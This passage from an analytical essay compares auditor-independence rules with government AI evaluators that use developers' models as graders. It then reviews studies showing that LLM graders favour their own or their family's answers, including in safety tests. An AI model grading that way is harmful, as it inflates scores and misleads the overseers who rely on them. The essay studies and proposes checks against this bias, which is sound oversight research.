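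Nearly all the services on the banned list are ones an auditor sells to a client. Government evaluators have little to sell to Anthropic or OpenAI. They are the companies' customers, and Rule 2-01 is lenient about auditors buying from their clients.

### Buying from the company under audit

An auditor may not have any direct business relationship with a client, or any indirect one that is material, meaning large enough to matter. The ban also covers relationships with the client's directors, officers and any owners who have significant influence over the client. The SEC adopted the "significant influence" test in 2020 to replace "substantial stockholders", according to CAQ (2021), the trade body for American audit firms. The SEC exempts an auditor who is "a consumer in the ordinary course of business", so a firm can buy phone service from a telephone company it audits.

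The *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, which many countries outside the United States follow, leads to a similar result. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which wrote the code, revised it for new technology in 2023. Under the revised text, buying goods or services from an audit client, including a licence for its technology, does not usually threaten the auditor's independence if the purchase is in the normal course of business and at arm's length, but a large or unusual purchase may.

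A government evaluator that opens an ordinary account and pays the published price for a grader fits this exception well. The sums are usually small. Suppose the grader reads 1,000 tokens for each answer (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word) and writes 300. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written when Anthropic launched it. At those prices, grading the 1,500 answers in the earlier example would cost about $11. Having it read 500 agent transcripts of 60,000 words each would cost about $120, plus a little for its notes. An evaluator that accepts free credits for grading therefore saves almost nothing and has to explain why it accepted a favour. Tester models cost more because they work through long conversations turn by turn.

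The consumer exception is harder to apply to special access. In 2024 Anthropic supplied US AISI with a helpful-only Claude to use as a grader, and no ordinary customer could have bought that model. That alone does not make the arrangement improper, since auditors also see ledgers that the public cannot, and an evaluator needs unusual access to the target model to test it properly. But this reason for special access to the target does not extend to the grader. Attacking a non-public Claude was like inspecting a client's books, while grading the results with one was like using equipment that the client had lent on terms unavailable to anyone else. US AISI had a sound reason to borrow the grader, but the consumer exception still would not cover the loan.

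Accounting firms are now making the same distinction in their dealings with the same companies. KPMG agreed in May 2026 to build Claude into the platform for its tax and consulting work, and Anthropic has announced deals with Deloitte and PwC to develop products for particular industries. The Dig's *An auditor independence preview and several other silly SEC and DOJ proposals* (2026), by the accounting journalist Francine McKenna, treats such alliances as conflicts that would stop a firm from auditing Anthropic. A firm that develops and markets a product with Anthropic has a stake in its success, while an accountant who uses Claude to summarise a contract is a customer.

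The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, agrees with the basic principle. "You can't have direct business relationships with audit clients," he said in an interview summarised by the New York accountants' society NYSSCPA in December 2025. He added that it becomes complicated when a firm partners with a company it does not audit. Evaluators face a similar difficulty, because a supplier whose models are not being evaluated this month may have a new model to test next month.

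AISI and Anthropic build on each other's software, a relationship somewhere between a purchase and an alliance. AISI adapted Anthropic's tool Petri for its sabotage study, and Petri runs on Inspect, a testing framework that AISI wrote and released. Both tools are free for anyone to use, and neither organisation earns a fee from the other's work. Their tie is therefore much weaker than KPMG's, but an informed outsider would want to know about it.

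The consumer exception covers commercial ties and assumes that the product has no bearing on the audit opinion. An auditor's phone service doesn't affect its judgment of whether the telephone company's profits are real, but a grader model's output may determine whether the model being evaluated passes. Paying list price therefore addresses the financial concern but doesn't show that the grades are reliable.

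### Relying on information from the client

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator that Congress set up in 2002, has a standard on audit evidence, AS 1105. It requires an auditor who uses information produced by the audited company to test that information's accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over them. The auditor must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose.

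Suppose a furniture maker gives its auditor a list of unpaid customer invoices. The auditor tests the list's accuracy by picking some entries and looking for a signed delivery note for each. She cannot test completeness this way, because checking entries on the list, however many, will not reveal an invoice that someone left off. She has to start in the warehouse, pick some delivery notes, and see whether the matching invoices are on the list.

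By this standard, AISI's staff tested mostly for accuracy when they checked the sabotage grader's flags and the 2024 judge's marks of compliance, because both checks started from items the grader had already picked out. AgentHarm was the only case where they also tested for completeness, by reading every sample. Checking a random sample of everything the target produced would also test for completeness, with less reading.

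AS 1105 does not strictly apply to a grade, even by analogy, because the grade was produced by the developer's model following the evaluator's rubric, not by the developer itself. But the reason for the rule still applies. The client controls how its information is produced and the auditor does not, and the developer has similar control over how the grader is made. The auditor's other option, testing the company's controls, is mostly unavailable to an evaluator. It would require examining how the supplier trained the grader and what it does to keep the model's marking from shifting. Suppliers rarely give customers that much access, so the evaluator is left with testing the output.

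### What auditors' regulators say about AI tools

Auditors also use AI models, and their regulators have begun to set rules for how they do so. Under the 2023 revisions to the international code, an accountant who intends to use a technology's output must determine whether it is appropriate for the purpose. Relevant factors include how heavily the accountant will rely on the output, whether the accountant can understand it, and whether anyone has tested the technology for that use. AISI's comparison of grader marks with expert marks on each new question set would go a long way towards meeting this standard, which a general claim that a model is good at grading would not satisfy.

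PCAOB staff asked audit firms about generative AI in 2024 and found that the firms used it mainly for administration and research. The firms said people still had to supervise the work and remained responsible for it. That year the board also amended its standards on how auditors analyse electronic data, including data that a client received from outside and passed on to the auditor.

The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audit in June 2025, along with a review of how the six largest firms approve new automated tools. The firms had procedures for certifying tools before use, but they did not systematically measure how those tools then affected audit quality. Government evaluators could easily make the same mistake. A grader that agreed with experts on last year's target model may do worse on a new one with a different writing style, but would still be certified.

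The American rules may soon change. In a speech published as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025), the SEC's chief accountant said that his office was beginning to explore whether AI called for updates to the independence framework. By June 2026 he was denying that the SEC wanted to weaken the framework. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (2026) reports that his office was updating its published answers to common questions for the first time in about six years. He also wants the PCAOB to reconsider ethics rules that it adopted as a temporary measure more than twenty years ago and that now conflict with newer ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026).

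The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, is weighing how technology and private equity affect auditor independence. *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026) reports that one former PCAOB member thinks the institute should hear more from technology companies. A plan to ease post-Enron rules could cost audit firms more than $400 million in fees, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). Since the firms would lose money, the plan probably reduces compulsory audit work and does little to loosen their ties to clients. An evaluator that models its policy on any of these rules should state which year's version it copied.

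### The five threats

The international code relies more on a procedure than on bans. Accountants must identify threats to their independence, judge how serious each one is, and then remove the cause, apply a safeguard, or turn down the work. The code names five threats: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Each takes a different form depending on whether a government evaluator buys a model at list price, receives free or special access, or belongs to a government that has a partnership with the supplier.

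A self-interest threat exists when a financial or other interest might sway the accountant's judgement. The threat is slight when an evaluator pays list price, because it pays for what it uses and can stop. It is greater when the evaluator has free or special access that it could lose. AISI also has a financial tie to developers through the Alignment Project, a research fund it launched in July 2025. Anthropic is among the fund's backers, and OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to it in February 2026. The money goes to outside researchers and not to AISI's testers, which reduces the threat, but the SEC would probably take an interest if an accounting firm ran a charitable fund with its audit clients' money.

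Partnerships give the wider government, as well as the testing team, an interest in its relationship with AI developers. On the day it renamed AISI in February 2025, the British government announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on using Claude in public services. It signed another with OpenAI that July, covering investment in British data centres, the use of OpenAI's models in government, and closer technical exchange with AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes AISI, represents the government in both partnerships. In the United States, the General Services Administration arranged in August 2025 for federal agencies to have ChatGPT, and then Claude, for $1 for a year.

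A minister who has just announced a company's investment has a reason to hope that its next model does well, and an outsider who knew this would take it into account, even though nothing in these agreements suggests that an official has pressured a tester. A government can also have a reason to want a model to do badly. The Trump administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models, so CAISI may have to test a company that is in dispute with its own government. The SEC's guidance refers to a mutual "or conflicting" interest, and a harsh finding from CAISI would need the same scrutiny as a favorable one. In either case, a written rule that nobody working on the partnership may see or edit results before publication would be easy to adopt.

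Self-review is the threat that accountants will fail to judge their own earlier work properly. An evaluator can face the same threat if it advises a developer, but not from buying a model at any price, because it did not build the model. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described how CAISI and AISI had attacked their safeguards and reported weaknesses, which the companies then repaired. This work was valuable and probably made the models safer, but if the same testers later measure how well the safeguards hold, they are partly judging their own recommendations. An accounting firm would have to use separate people or give up one of the jobs.

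Self-review can also occur without a human reviewer. When a Claude model grades Claude's answers, the developer's idea of a good answer has shaped both the answers and the grades. The code was written for people and firms, so a human auditor could comply with it fully while this kind of self-review took place.

Advocacy means promoting a client's position so far that it compromises the accountant's objectivity. A customer paying list price has no reason to do this, but CAISI's mandate puts it in a more difficult position. In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave CAISI the job of testing American technology and the job of guarding it against burdensome foreign regulation. The commerce secretary's boast about the DeepSeek report, three months later, was in keeping with the second job. CAISI's measurements may be sound, but where the scoring leaves room for judgement, as it does with political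 narratives, a sceptical reader has to trust an agency with a duty to promote American companies.

A familiarity threat arises when a long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic to the client or too ready to accept its work. It is the one threat that paying full price does not reduce. A team that has spent two years tuning its prompts for one family of models may come to see the way those models grade as normal. Staff also move between the evaluators and the companies. AISI's Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the institute. By analogy with Rule 2-01, he should stay out of tests of models that those companies built while he was there, but those models are now obsolete. A cooling-off period for testers who leave for a developer would be more useful, since they may have recently decided how to test its models.

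Evaluators might rotate suppliers as audit firms rotate partners, and could do so more often than every five years, since few models stay in service that long. But while a new partner reads the same accounts under the same standards, a new grader may mark more strictly than the old one, making this year's scores impossible to compare with last year's. An evaluator that changes graders would need to run the old and new graders on the same answers for a while.

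Intimidation is real or perceived pressure that keeps the accountant from acting objectively. Even an evaluator that buys at list price can lose its account, and one with special access can lose more, including access to the target model. A partnership may also bring pressure from the evaluator's own government. No one has to make an explicit threat, because testers who know that access is voluntary can work out what they might lose by writing a hostile report.

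### Where the comparison fails

In a financial audit, the company under examination pays the examiner, and most of the rules exist to limit the damage this can do. For instance, the SEC bans fees that depend on the result and does not let a partner's pay depend on selling other services to the client. Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, and developers do not pay either body for evaluations. In this respect, government evaluators start from a better position than any accounting firm. Anyone who treats every Claude grader as another Arthur Andersen overlooks this difference.

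Audit independence rules protect people's judgement, on the assumption that bias can affect a result only by influencing somebody. A biased grading model can change the result directly. If it gives an extra ten points to answers in its own style, the regulator's staff will publish a score that is ten points too high, even if they are incorruptible, own no shares in the company and have never met anyone who works there. Share bans, rotation and cooling-off periods would not correct the error.

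A trading standards inspector who weighs a butcher's meat on the butcher's own scales has a similar problem, however honest she is. She would test the scales with a known weight before trusting them, or bring her own scales. The closest equivalent to a known weight for a grader is a set of answers that experts have already scored, although this is a less exact standard because experts disagree with one another.

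An outright ban would also be much harder to apply here than in accounting, where a client can usually hire another firm if one has a conflict. CAISI's reports on Chinese models compare them with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so both companies are in effect clients in the same test. A rule against using any participant's model would exclude two of the strongest suppliers from such comparisons. When AISI tests one developer's models alone, it could at least avoid that developer's graders, but then it would be relying on a competitor. Accountants do not normally borrow equipment from a client's rival, so the SEC does not need a rule for that situation.

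### Whether independence rules work

The audit rules are a good guide only if they improve audits. The evidence for the most famous rule, the ban on selling other services to audit clients, is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, studied the fees that about 3,000 American companies disclosed in 2001. Companies that paid a larger share of their auditor's fees for non-audit services made larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that leave room for managers' judgement. They were also more likely to report profits that just met or slightly beat analysts' forecasts. Both may be signs that an auditor let managers shape the figures.

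Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) studied the same question in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, with a sample of similar size. A company that is growing quickly or doing unusually well may have large accruals for honest reasons and may also buy more consulting. Once they adjusted for performance, they found no systematic evidence that auditors had given up their independence for fees.

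*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) used a more direct measure. It examined which of 1,158 financially distressed companies had received a going-concern opinion, an auditor's public warning that the company might not survive. Clients hate these warnings, so an auditor with valuable consulting work to protect should have been more reluctant to issue one. The study found no significant link between non-audit fees and going-concern opinions.

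Congress had banned auditors from designing financial systems or doing internal audit work for the companies they audit. To test whether the government was right, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) examined companies that later had to correct their published accounts. Fees for the two banned services showed no consistent association with corrections. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned more about the business. Corrections were more common among companies that bought more unspecified services from their auditors.

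None of these studies assigned fees at random, and all of them used indirect measures of independence, so they cannot show that the ban was useless. They do show that the harm from a conflict of interest is hard to find in outcomes, even with thousands of companies and public fees. Seeing no obvious favouritism in a dozen government evaluations with undisclosed graders is much weaker evidence than these studies provide.

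Rotation has somewhat better support. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, used unusual Chinese data that showed companies' figures before and after the audit. Auditors corrected the figures more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The first-year effect suggests that a new partner notices things the previous one missed. The last-year effect is more interesting because the partner had not yet changed, which suggests that auditors are more careful when they expect someone else to look at their work.

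Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but an experiment gives reason not to depend on it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and they exaggerated more when they knew the estimators would learn of this incentive. The estimators allowed for the bias, but not nearly enough. Naming a grader in a report will not make it exaggerate, but readers may well allow too little for its bias, particularly if the report gives no measure of how far off its marks are.

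The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the state regulator. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers remeasured a random sample of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

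Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because a false certificate had become harder to get. But the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

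Government evaluators already have part of the Gujarat reform, because the company under test does not pay them. But they seldom have the return visit, in which someone else re-measures a random sample that includes the passes. Re-marking a fifth of 1,500 answers at five minutes each would take an expert 25 hours. The Gujarat auditors knew that the engineers might come to repeat their measurements, and became more careful. An AI grader will mark the same way whether or not anyone checks it afterwards, so the evaluator has to use the second set of marks to correct the score or replace the grader.

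## What experiments show about graders favouring their own output

A grader shows self-preference when it scores its own output higher than the quality warrants, and family preference when it does the same for other models by the same developer. Claude Opus would show self-preference by marking its own essay too generously, and family preference by marking Claude Sonnet's essay too generously. A high mark alone does not prove either bias, because the essay may deserve it, as when Opus ranks its own essay above a rival's and experienced teachers agree.

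To detect whether a grader favours its own output, an experimenter needs to know how good each answer is and to separate favouritism from general leniency. A grader that gives every model two marks too many is lenient but isn't favouring its own output. Researchers have handled these problems differently, which explains much of the disagreement among their results.

### Recognition and predictability

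Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that graders favour their own work because they can recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model its own summary beside one by a person or another model. In one test the model had to pick its own summary, and in another the better one. GPT-4 identified its own work 73.5% of the time with no special training.

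The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on about 500 examples to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. Their preference for their own summaries also rose, roughly linearly with accuracy across the fine-tuned versions. This is good evidence that recognition and preference are linked, but it doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, because training a model to notice its own style might raise both separately.

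Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered a rival explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so researchers can measure how predictable a text is to the model. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, because it wrote by choosing likely tokens. Wataoka and colleagues found that graders gave higher marks than people did to text that was predictable to the grader. If this explanation is right, a grader can favour its own output without recognising it, and would also overrate text by others in a familiar style.

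The two explanations lead to different advice. If graders favour text because they recognise it as their own, an evaluator might disguise who wrote it. If they favour predictable text, removing the author's name won't reduce the bias, and they should also favour output from the same developer's other models, since a developer's models tend to write alike.

### When a grader is right to prefer its own answer

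A strong model often prefers its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines how often that explains the preference, using mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks whose answers a program can check. Eleven open-weight graders from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each grader judged every pair in both orders, because graders often favour whichever answer comes first. The main analysis covers only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

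Models that solved more problems were also better at grading them, and most of their preference for their own answers was justified. When the largest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it chose its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a grader's own answer is the correct one in 240 of 250 pairs. The grader chooses its own answer in all 240, and also in nine of the ten pairs where that answer is wrong. It is then right about 96% of the time when it chooses its own answer, but it recognises only one of its ten mistakes. An evaluator that checked only overall accuracy would conclude that this grader performs well.

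The 86% figure does not prove favouritism, because a grader that cannot solve a problem may find any plausible wrong solution convincing, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control to separate these explanations. They took questions that the grader had answered wrongly or less well, replaced its answer with an equally poor one from another model, and measured how strongly the grader preferred this stand-in to the better answer. They counted as self-preference only the difference between this and the grader's preference for its own answer.

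On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% of being the better one. It gave the stand-ins, which were other models' wrong answers, about 34%. That leaves 20 percentage points for self-preference, but from only 20 questions. A small Llama model gave its own wrong answers 31%, slightly less than it gave the stand-ins. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have counted exceeded the control. The team also repeated the news-summary experiment, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own worse summaries less than those of other models.

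This is a serious correction to the early work, but it provides limited reassurance about using frontier models as graders today. Most of the graders tested were small or old, and the larger ones tended to keep more of their bias. On the knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points after the correction. If a stand-in comes from the grader's own family, the subtraction also removes any family preference from the measured bias. A grader that accepts a third of other models' wrong answers is also a poor grader, even if it favours no model.

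### Yes-or-no criteria

Most of these experiments asked a grader to choose between two answers, while a government evaluator more often gives it one answer and a marking guide. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested a setup closer to the evaluator's. Graders decided whether an answer met each of a list of criteria, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. A program checked whether each criterion was met, so the graders' errors could not be explained as differences in taste.

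One measure of self-preference uses only criteria that an answer has failed. It divides the share of failures that a grader wrongly passes in its own answers by the average share it wrongly passes in unrelated models' answers. If a grader wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and an average of 8% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5, so it is 50% more likely to pass a failure when the answer is its own. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the grader is.

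On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, six of the 12 graders had ratios above 1.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20. The effect was much weaker on IFEval, which tests whether models follow simple formatting instructions, and only two graders had ratios clearly above 1.

GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, but it was also the most accurate grader on that benchmark, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A grader that makes few errors can have a very high ratio and still change a score only modestly. For example, suppose a grader wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models', and each model fails 40% of the tests. It would add four percentage points to its own score and 0.2 to the others'. That is a much smaller effect than one might expect from a ratio of 20, though four points would matter in a close comparison.

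Strong models' mistakes may also be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues sorted the programming answers into four bands by how hard they were for all 12 graders to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the bands and fell to zero in the easiest. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, the ratio was 6 overall but about 1 in the hardest band. Difficulty therefore explains part of the effect, and more of it for some graders than for others.

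HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with 48,562 criteria written by people, leaves more room for judgement. The researchers had no answer key, so they used the majority vote of five models as a reference. After allowing for each grader's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself four to five extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The Llama graders showed no such preference. Criteria about communication or emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy, and so did negative criteria, which deduct marks from answers that meet them.

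The same comparison suggests that using a competitor's model as the grader may not avoid the problem. GPT-5 overrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about two points, and Sonnet overrated GPT-5 by about as much, slightly more than it overrated itself. These differences are small, and one of the five votes in the reference was Sonnet's, which would hide some of its self-preference, but the results give no evidence that models grade a competitor's output harshly.

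### Keeping the answer fixed and changing the grader

Researchers can also measure bias without an answer key by having several models grade the same answer. If the grader from the same family as the model that wrote the answer gives it a higher score than the other graders do, the answer's quality cannot explain the difference, because every grader scored the same text.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight model families as graders (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Each family graded every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. The grader divided one point between the two answers each time, so an average of 0.5 means a family won half the time.

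The Qwen grader gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620, while the other graders gave them 0.544. The difference of 7.6 percentage points is the part that depends on who graded. The Qwen grader gave other families' answers an average of 0.460, but that larger gap of 0.160 partly reflects the quality of the answers, since the other graders also rated Qwen's answers highest. Yi's grader had the same bias as Qwen's, giving its own family's answers 0.497 when the other three graders gave them 0.421. It gave other families almost exactly the same marks as its own, which hid the bias because Yi's answers were weaker. Comparing a grader's marks for its own family with its marks for others can therefore overstate or understate its bias.

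Graders from all four model families favoured models from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for human judgements of quality on a subset of the answers. The results also give some support to the idea that graders reward predictable text. On average, a grader assigned each token a probability of about one half when a model from its own family had written the text, and about one quarter otherwise. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues rightly decline to call predictability the cause, since good answers may also be more predictable.

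The graders were also inconsistent. Reversing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55% of cases, and in 79% for Gemma. The researchers counted each reversal as a tie, which prevents position from creating a false family preference but also dilutes any real one. All of these models date from 2024, and none came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a medical study by Stanford researchers, tested much newer models on 620 questions that American physicians had asked about real cases. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question, and then each model ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. To measure self-preference, the researchers subtracted the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven gave it. If the others ranked an answer fourth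 on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the bias is two places.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own answers up by nearly three places, Claude Opus 5 by about one, and the smaller Qwen model by a third of a place. Opus ranked its own answer above 99% of its competitors, but most of that high ranking was deserved, because the other graders also put Opus first by a wide margin. The bias was smaller in simulated patient consultations, between 0.5 and 0.6 places, and did not clearly change as the conversations grew longer.

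The other models' assessments are a weak substitute for a doctor's, and the study's physician review is unfinished. GPT-5.6 Sol might have detected real strengths in its answers that the other models missed, but it is less plausible that all eight models detected strengths mainly in their own answers.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared AI graders with human annotators, who judged 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. It examined 12 combinations in which the grader belonged to the same family as one of the models that wrote the answers. In nine of them, the grader favoured the related model's answers more than the annotators and unrelated graders did. The preference was strongest for overall quality and naturalness.

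### Hidden names and altered style

Hiding the author's name did not reduce self-preference in the medical study. The graders in all the results above could not see the names, so they were responding to something in the text. When Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of the questions with each answer labelled, the average bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 places, a reduction of about 8%.

A Korean team reached almost the opposite result in an experiment where the models wrote no prose, so no grader could recognise or reward its own style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models a list of 200 prewritten story elements and asked each to choose 20 that would make a good story. The models then rated their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average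 marks. The difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each grader, and left out two graders that put more than four fifths of their marks on two neighbouring scores.

Next, they labelled selections of similar quality either "your own selection" or "another language model", and some of the labels were false. The label alone moved the average score by 0.43 points, whether or not it was true. Most graders raised their marks for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. In a follow-up with full research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall mark by 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered the mark for feasibility.

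The two studies used different labels, which may explain why labels mattered so much in only one of them. The words "your own selection" directly identify the selection as the grader's. A grader shown the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" has to recognise it as its own, and models often can't reliably identify which version they are. The Korean team had also matched the selections for quality, so even a small effect from the label could change the mark. An evaluator should remove any label that identifies the grader as the author, but should not expect this to remove the bias that comes from style. Removing such labels could matter if the software puts the target's answer into the grader's own earlier turn in a conversation.

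Chae and colleagues regard their blind results as evidence against the predictability theory, because each model had a distinctive taste in story elements and still did not favour its own choices. But the elements were worded identically for every model, so the experiment shows that a familiar choice of ideas did not earn extra marks and provides less evidence about familiar prose.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2026), Mahbub and Feng found that replacing a few words with synonyms made graders less likely to choose their own answers. Some of the preference returned when the researchers evened out the style more completely. Rewriting is also a problem for safety tests, because a paraphrase can drop the temperature or line of code that made an answer dangerous.

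### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. A grader has less room for favouritism when it checks an answer for commas than when it decides whether a doctor's advice is clear. This would explain why AISI's graders, which worked from detailed guidance on short factual answers, showed no sign of self-preference in their average marks. Programming fits this pattern less well. Whether code works is an objective question, but a grader that reads code without running it can still miss a fault, and may be most likely to miss the kind of fault it makes itself.

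Self-preference also depends on how a grader gives its verdict. Pombal and colleagues found considerably more of it when graders chose between two answers than when they checked criteria or scored each answer. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers more than two places too high but scored them 0.75 points too low on a five-point scale. An evaluator that looked only at the scores would conclude that Terra underrates its own answers.

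The choice of baseline may affect measured bias more than anything else. Comparing a grader's choices with the correct answers counts every mistake it makes about its own work, including those caused by confusion rather than favouritism. Roytburg's control removes the mistakes caused by confusion, but may also remove some of the grader's preference for models in its own family. Comparing the grader with other graders needs no answer key but treats their shared opinion as correct. These methods can give very different figures for the same model even when all are calculated correctly, so a bias figure means little unless the report names the baseline.

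The age of the models tested may explain some of the difference between these results, but not all of it. Roytburg and colleagues, who found that little bias remained after their control, relied heavily on small models from 2024, while the medical study tested models from 2026 and found self-preference in every one. But Chae and colleagues also used mostly 2026 models and found no clear self-preference in their blind test. The three studies also differ in task and method, so they cannot show whether the bias is growing. There is some evidence that the bias may not fade as models improve. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that greater ability often did not go with lower bias, and that some of the best judges of quality strongly favoured their own output.

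### What the tested remedies leave behind

The most popular remedy is a panel of graders from different developers. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five models on the instruction-following test and found less self-preference than in each model's own verdicts, though some remained. Including accurate graders helped more than including graders from different model families. A panel is not always more accurate than a single grader. In Mikhailov and colleagues' test, a vote of the five best graders agreed with people slightly less well than Gemini 2.5 Pro did alone.

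Panels can also introduce bias. If an evaluator averages the marks of a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini grader, and each adds six points to answers from its own family, models from all three families gain two points, while a model from DeepSeek or Z.ai gains nothing. The panel treats the three American companies equally but biases the comparison between American and Chinese models, which CAISI's reports on Chinese models are meant to make. Adding a Chinese grader would reduce this bias, and so would leaving out every grader related to a target, if enough good ones remained.

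The choice of panel affects the results even among weaker models. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel drawn from four model families with panels in which one grader shared a family with one of the two competing models. The winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons. Even a balanced panel cannot correct a mistake that all its members make.

Graders also favour their own output less when they compare answers on separate dimensions instead of giving one overall verdict. Yang and colleagues had two reference models score 2,000 answers, then paired answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of ten, so that a fair grader should have no reason to prefer its own. Comparing on separate dimensions reduced the graders' bias by 31.5% on average. Human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases, so some of the remaining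 preference may reflect real differences in quality.

In the instruction-following experiment, graders that saw one criterion at a time showed slightly more self-preference than graders that saw the whole list, so splitting a grading task further does not necessarily reduce the bias. Dropping the criteria on which graders disagreed did reduce it, but in a safety test those criteria might cover the difficult cases that most need an expert.

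Asking a grader to reason at length before giving its verdict has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that it made graders less likely to defend their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, who controlled for general confusion, found that it reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in others, including several from the Qwen family. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, more reasoning effort did not reduce the bias on simple instructions.

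### What carries over to a safety evaluation

The closest evidence comes from *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a child-safety test that sent 500 risky prompts to seven frontier models. Some prompts came from an adult trying to manipulate a child, and others from a child who was becoming dependent on a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers. The researchers weighted the three models' scores to match the judgements of parents and a clinical psychologist, which gave Claude 70% of the weight.

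Claude models also performed best. Claude Fable 5 failed on 2.3% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 on 58%. When the researchers compared the failure rates each grader alone would have produced, they saw no strong pattern of graders favouring their own family. Opus 4.6 also still did well when they removed it from the grading panel.

A more sensitive analysis, which adjusted for each grader's strictness and each target's quality, did find a bias. The odds that a grader would call an answer unacceptable were about 30% lower when the answer came from the grader's own family. If unrelated graders would fail 30% of a model's answers, a related one would fail about 23%. The analysis covered one model from each grader's developer, so these graders were marking their own answers. A seven-point difference would not change the order of models whose failure rates are 50 points apart, but it could decide whether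 a model stayed under a fixed limit of 25%.

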